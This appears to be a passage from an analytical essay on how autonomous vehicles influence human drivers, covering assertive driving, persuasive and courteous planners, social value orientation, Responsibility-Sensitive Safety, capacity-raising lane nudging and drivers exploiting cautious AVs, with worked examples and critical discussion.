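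Suppose B brakes hard when A is halfway into the middle lane. An engineer could put ReD in A's place and see whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. That is a fair test of A's emergency response, but not of whether A was right to expect C to make room, because ReD replaces A's driver and C's response still has to come from something else. Waymo mentions interactions between road users as a possible extension of the model, not as a present use.

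### What road data can show about interaction

On the road, the AV encounters real people, but the usual measure, the crash rate, leaves out nearly everything about how they respond. Waymo (2026) compares its vehicles with human drivers by counting the crashes each was involved in, regardless of fault. A merge in which C slowed willingly and one in which C was forced to brake hard both count as no crash. The total distance, which Waymo puts at more than 270 million miles by the end of June, makes the crash rates more precise but doesn't show how other drivers responded.

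An operator could measure other drivers' responses directly, because the AV's sensors record what the driver behind does. Suppose drivers behind brake harder than 3 m/s² after 3% of human lane changes and 4% of the AV's. About 5,300 lane changes of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than a comparison of serious crashes requires, and a large fleet could collect them quickly.

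Comparing the AV with human drivers would be fair only if both entered similar gaps. An AV that merges only when the driver behind has already slowed down will have an excellent record, but its forecasts of how people respond to a nudge will remain untested. To test them, the operator would have to randomise some of the AV's harmless choices.

Effects further along the chain are even harder to measure. Suppose C slows for A, then D pulls out and E hits D. Waymo's comparison does not count this crash because A, the AV, was not involved. By then A may also be too far ahead for its sensors to record the crash. Detecting such effects would take cameras that cover the whole road, like those that followed the 100 modified cars on Interstate 24, and enough data on traffic without the AV to show how often such crashes happen anyway.

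## When may a vehicle use its influence over other drivers?

Predicting C's reactions perfectly would let A work out how to make C slow down, but not whether it should. A can't avoid that decision by staying out of everyone's way, because merging slows C and stopping at the end of its lane delays the drivers behind it.

### Assertive driving

One view is that influence is part of ordinary driving, and that an AV which never uses it holds everyone up. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that drivers can annoy others by being too conservative as well as too aggressive. Waymo's cars used to be too conservative. When one reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it would always let the other go, as the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

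Waymo changed this in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive disrupt it. David Margines, another Waymo product director, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable and does what people expect of other humans (SFist, 2025, *It's Not Your Imagination*).

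Margines' argument works well for the four-way stop, where hesitation leaves both drivers guessing. It works less well for some of the other behaviour people noticed. Bindley describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling and another that police pulled over for an illegal U-turn. At the merge, A's indicator gives C's driver time to make room, so an AV that doesn't signal is harder to predict, however confidently it drives. (Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents, but said that the software is designed to respect the rules of the road.)

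Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) also bases good driving, including courtesy, on what people on the road ought to do rather than on what they can be expected to do given past behaviour. SFist reports, however, that Waymos had started to roll forward at crossings once a pedestrian was nearly clear. Most human drivers do this, although it is technically illegal.

The change's effect on safety is also unclear. Margines said Waymo's data showed that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Complaints about passivity also continued. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) quotes a reader who describes Waymos freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and causing traffic jams. The regulator investigating Avride named assertiveness as a possible fault, but California did not give assertiveness as a reason for barring Waymo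 from freeways.

### Persuading a driver to go second

In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) present a planner designed to change what the other driver intends to do. In their simulation, an AV and a human-driven car approach a junction at right angles, each about 20 m away and travelling at about 4 m/s. Whichever car reaches its line first has the right of way. The AV's reward accounts for its own progress, its own effort and collisions, but not the other driver's delay.

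The planner by He and colleagues uses the two roles from Liu and colleagues' merging planner, a leader who intends to proceed and a follower who intends to yield, but lets the driver's role change during the encounter. The simulated driver watches the AV, estimates its role by Bayes' rule, and may then switch to the role opposite the AV's. If the AV drives like a leader for the first part of its plan, the driver may become a follower after concluding that the AV won't yield. The planner considers both roles the driver might have before and after a possible switch, and it rejects any plan with more than a 2% chance of bringing the cars too close.

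The table shows what happened when the driver began as a leader, with 1,000 runs in each row:

| AV's planner | Chance of switching that the AV assumed | Driver's actual chance of switching | AV went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no persuasion | – | – | 0% |
| Persuasive | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Persuasive | 100% | 30% | 78.1% |
| Persuasive | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 100% | 0% |

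No run led to a collision. The sudden drop between 98% and 95% occurs because a 5% chance that the driver doesn't switch exceeds the planner's 2% limit. So the AV gave up trying to go ahead of drivers who would certainly have yielded. An AV that wrongly assumed certainty usually went first, even with reluctant drivers. An engineer who looked only at how often the AV went first would therefore pick the overconfident setting.

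That would be a mistake, since the simulated drivers followed the same kind of model the planner used to predict them, and none of them sped up out of irritation. He and his colleagues intend to test the planner with people.

Calling this "persuasion" also makes it sound better than it is, because the driver's only new reason to yield is that the AV looks as if it won't. A does the same at the merge when it pushes. C's driver still chooses whether to yield, but A has made a crash the alternative.

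### Counting the other driver's loss

A second view is that an AV may influence people, but should count what it costs them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that planners which model reactions, such as the 2016 leader-follower planner, had begun to cut people off and inch forward at junctions. Their remedy is to add a term to the AV's cost. With $J$ for cost, and the letters from the merge, it reads

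$$J_A = J_A^{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\ J_C - J_C^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$J_C$ is the cost to C's driver under A's plan, $J_C^{\text{alt}}$ is the cost to them under some alternative, and $\lambda$ is the weight A gives to the difference. A incurs a penalty for making C's driver worse off but gets no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues chose this asymmetry because people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

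In the two-by-two merge, C gets 3 if A waits and 2 if A pushes and C yields, so when A pushes, C loses 1 point and A gains 4. If a courteous A gives C's loss a weight of $\lambda$ relative to its own, it pushes only if $4 - \lambda > 0$, or when $\lambda$ is less than 4.

The result depends on which alternative the AV's behavior is compared with, and Sun and colleagues try three: the AV is absent, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as it was. At the merge, the AV leaves C undisturbed under all three. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an AV coming from the left. Under the first two, the human could have turned at once, so the courteous AV slows down. Under the third, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the AV goes first without leaving them worse off.

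Choosing an alternative means deciding what the other driver was entitled to, and the formula doesn't determine that. The third option resembles ordinary right of way in this example, but it gives an odd result elsewhere. An AV that has been crawling in front of another driver can keep doing so without penalty, because its behavior is compared with continuing to crawl.

Sun and colleagues then asked whether people drive this way. They used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California to infer drivers' objective functions, once with the courtesy term and once without. On the other 53, the model with the courtesy term produced paths much closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind than the one without it.

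This is good evidence that the courtesy term describes how people merge, but weaker evidence that they are being courteous. A driver who leaves room for the car behind also lowers their own risk of being hit. The selfish model's safety term accounted for the distance to other cars but not how fast they were closing, so the courtesy term may have captured some of the danger that the safety term missed. Sun and colleagues also warn that designers may not want an AV to copy how people drive, and they offer no rule for setting $\lambda$.

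The method is also limited because the AV is courteous to only one person. In one of their simulations, a very courteous AV backed up to block a third car so that the human driver could pass. At the merge, when C slows down, D and the cars behind slow down too. If ten drivers each lose 1 point, A should push only when $\lambda$ is below 0.4, rather than below 4. Waiting also delays the drivers behind A, and a formula that includes only C leaves them out too.

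### Weighing one's own interest against another's

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. It can be written as an angle $\varphi$, as in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022):

$$R_{\text{total}} = \cos(\varphi)\, R_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, R_{\text{other}}$$

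At 0° only one's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. In the two-by-two merge, A prefers pushing to waiting if

$$4\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi > 3\sin\varphi,$$

which holds for any angle below about 76°. The tangent of that angle is 4, the same as the limit on $\lambda$. The two methods agree here because A cannot make C better off than it would be if A waited. If A could, the angle would give A credit for doing so and the courtesy term would not. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines them by using the angle to weight a courtesy term.

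Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT brought the angle into AV planning in 2019, mainly to predict people. According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, treating all drivers alike makes AVs overcautious at junctions, and the team wanted to avoid this. Their planner estimates each driver's angle and models the interaction as a game between drivers with those angles. In a statement that Autonomous Vehicle International published, the team reports that this reduced prediction error by 25% on 92 merges by human drivers.

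For example, if A waits, C gets 3 by holding its speed and 1 by yielding, while A gets 0 if C holds its speed and 1 if C yields. C's driver would make room unprompted only if their angle were above 63°. An AV that could recognise such drivers could choose to merge in front of them. But it would then repeatedly impose on generous drivers and leave selfish ones alone, even if its own angle were 45°, which gives others' payoffs the same weight as its own. Neither the angle nor the courtesy term prevents this, because both apply to one encounter at a time.

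*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) objects that the formula needs separate rewards for oneself and the other person, but some rewards, such as avoiding a collision, benefit both and are hard to assign to either. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) puts the best angle for traffic as a whole somewhere between pure selfishness and pure altruism. At 90°, which is pure altruism, A would wait at the end of its lane while a queue formed behind it.

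### Safety that does not depend on cooperation

Even if A is courteous, it may be wrong about whether C will yield. A third view is that an AV may invite cooperation but must stay safe without it. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) acknowledge that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one swerves into it. They ask instead that an AV never cause a crash and that it allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, much as the law expects of anyone whose actions could hurt others.

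They want a formal rule partly because driving data accumulates too slowly. Showing that an AV causes less than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, over 100 times the distance Waymo had reported by the end of June. If the planning software changed, those miles would have to be driven again.

The core of RSS is a minimum distance between a rear car and the car in front:

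$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case within certain limits, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ before braking at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

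Suppose A enters ahead of C, both at 20 m/s. Let C's driver take one second to respond, accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brake at 4 m/s², while A could brake at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

$$20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

A would have only 15 m, so under RSS it must not enter. If A entered anyway and C hit it, A would be to blame for cutting in.

A may still indicate, move to the edge of its lane and wait for C to respond. If C slows to 15 m/s, the minimum falls to about 27 m, so a driver who makes room also reduces the room A needs. This fits another RSS rule, that right of way is given and not taken. A may go once C has yielded, but not because C ought to yield or probably will. In Mountain View, Google's Lexus would have had to wait until the bus slowed. The rule also applies when the AV has priority, so if somebody else takes its turn, the AV must brake if it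 can.

The mathematics is sound. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of travel. But *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, states the condition: the guarantee holds when everyone complies. Whether C's driver will respond within one second is a prediction, even if it is about drivers in general and not this one. The minimum distance depends heavily on such predictions:

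| C's response time | Braking that A can count on from C | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

A may enter 15 m ahead of C under the last row's assumptions, but could hardly ever merge in busy traffic under the first row's. A driver who holds 20 m/s while looking at a phone for three seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², would need a gap of 85 m, which is larger than any in the table.

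Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. They want regulators to help set the values, but they also want AVs to drive nimbly enough not to block traffic, which favours less cautious values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes related methods that ignore any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. People do behave like that, as the speeding driver in the Cruise crash did, so such rules are more reliable for assigning fault than for preventing crashes.

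RSS is still better than a forecast hidden inside a neural network, because its assumptions are few, the same for every driver, and open for anyone to read and dispute.

### Moving people for the benefit of traffic

RSS limits danger but not delay or annoyance. An AV could gradually slow down in front of a driver, while keeping every required distance, until the driver gave up and changed lanes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes this as a way to fit more cars on the road.

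The idea relies on AVs being able to follow one another more closely than people can. In the example, cars are 4 m long and leave 30 m in front, except that an AV behind another AV leaves 11 m. If half the cars in a lane are AVs in random order, each car takes up 29.25 m on average. If all the AVs drive in one group, the average falls to 24.5 m and the lane holds 19% more cars. With these distances, rearranging the cars can raise the lane's capacity by at most about 20%. By a standard formula for congestion, that would halve the delay from congestion.

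The AVs first move to the lanes the calculation assigns them. In lanes meant only for AVs, any AV with a human driver behind it then uses the 2016 leader-follower planner to get that person to move right, typically by slowing down and relying on their impatience. Finally, the AVs in any remaining mixed lane close up into groups. In simulations with 20 cars on two lanes, capacity mostly fell between the calculated minimum and maximum. The human drivers were simulated, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that real people's differences could have a large effect.

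The benefit may also be smaller than 20% because the capacity formula is based on how closely cars fit together at a steady speed, and leaves out the disturbance from the lane changes needed to get them there. Some of the steps also add little. According to Lazar and colleagues' bound, perfecting the order of cars on a three-lane road adds at most about 6% once every car is in the best lane.

They do not consider whether drivers would agree to this. Road authorities also influence drivers to improve traffic, through lane closures and variable speed limits, but they use signs and act under laws that voters can change. A driver stuck behind a slowing AV does not know that a company is trying to influence them, and cannot object.

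One way to judge such influence is to ask whether it would still work if the driver knew its purpose. An indicator works better when C's driver understands it. A deliberate slowdown would probably work worse, since some people would refuse to move out of spite. The wave-smoothing car on the ring road passes this test easily, because it drove steadily and the people behind it benefited without having to move elsewhere.

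*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) also argues that AVs should change human driving for the good of the group, because people's altruism varies too much to be relied on. There is some evidence that people would make a sacrifice if asked. In a representative German survey on how AVs should distribute risk, participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users (Krügel and Uhl, 2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*). But that willingness does not give a robotaxi company permission to impose sacrifices on them.

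### When drivers take advantage of a cautious vehicle

Influence also runs the other way. Suppose a human driver is waiting to enter and an AV is coming up behind the gap, with the payoffs from the two-by-two game. If the approaching car had a human driver who yields with probability 0.575, pushing in would cost the waiting driver 6.2 points on average. If they recognise an AV and expect it to yield 99% of the time, pushing in gains them

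$$24 \times 0.99 - 20 \approx 3.8 \text{ points}.$$

They can do this without any ill will towards robots. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* makes the same argument from rational-choice theory, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose.

The accounts from San Francisco suggest that drivers had noticed. Bindley writes that a Waymo was sure to let in anyone trying to get around a car that was turning left, and compares the newer Waymos to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of. These anecdotes don't show how often people exploited the cars or whether the assertive software stopped them from doing so. An experiment would have to determine whether people cut in front of an AV because it is a machine or only because it is sure to stop. Experiments on drivers could borrow from the design of *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, in which participants delivered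 pizza on foot in virtual reality. In one part, they could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time.

The RSS rule on right of way makes the problem harder. An AV that must brake whenever another driver takes its turn is safe, but anyone who knows the rule can take its turn. Making the AV more assertive helps only up to a point. At a four-way stop, it can set off promptly when its turn comes, which deters drivers who were waiting to see if it would hesitate, but it must still brake for a driver who goes anyway.

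Drivers also learn what to expect from a fleet faster than from one person. A courteous human driver is one stranger among many, but thousands of Waymos run the same software, so what people learn from one applies to all of them. Assertiveness can also become less effective as drivers learn to expect it. Sagheb and colleagues point out that drivers may speed up to keep out an AV that has cut in before.

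The remaining deterrents are outside the planner. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* considers two, the wish to conform when others are watching and enforcement by the authorities. An AV's cameras could help enforcement by recording the number plate of everyone who cuts it off, though many drivers might object to that more than to being stuck behind an overcautious robotaxi.
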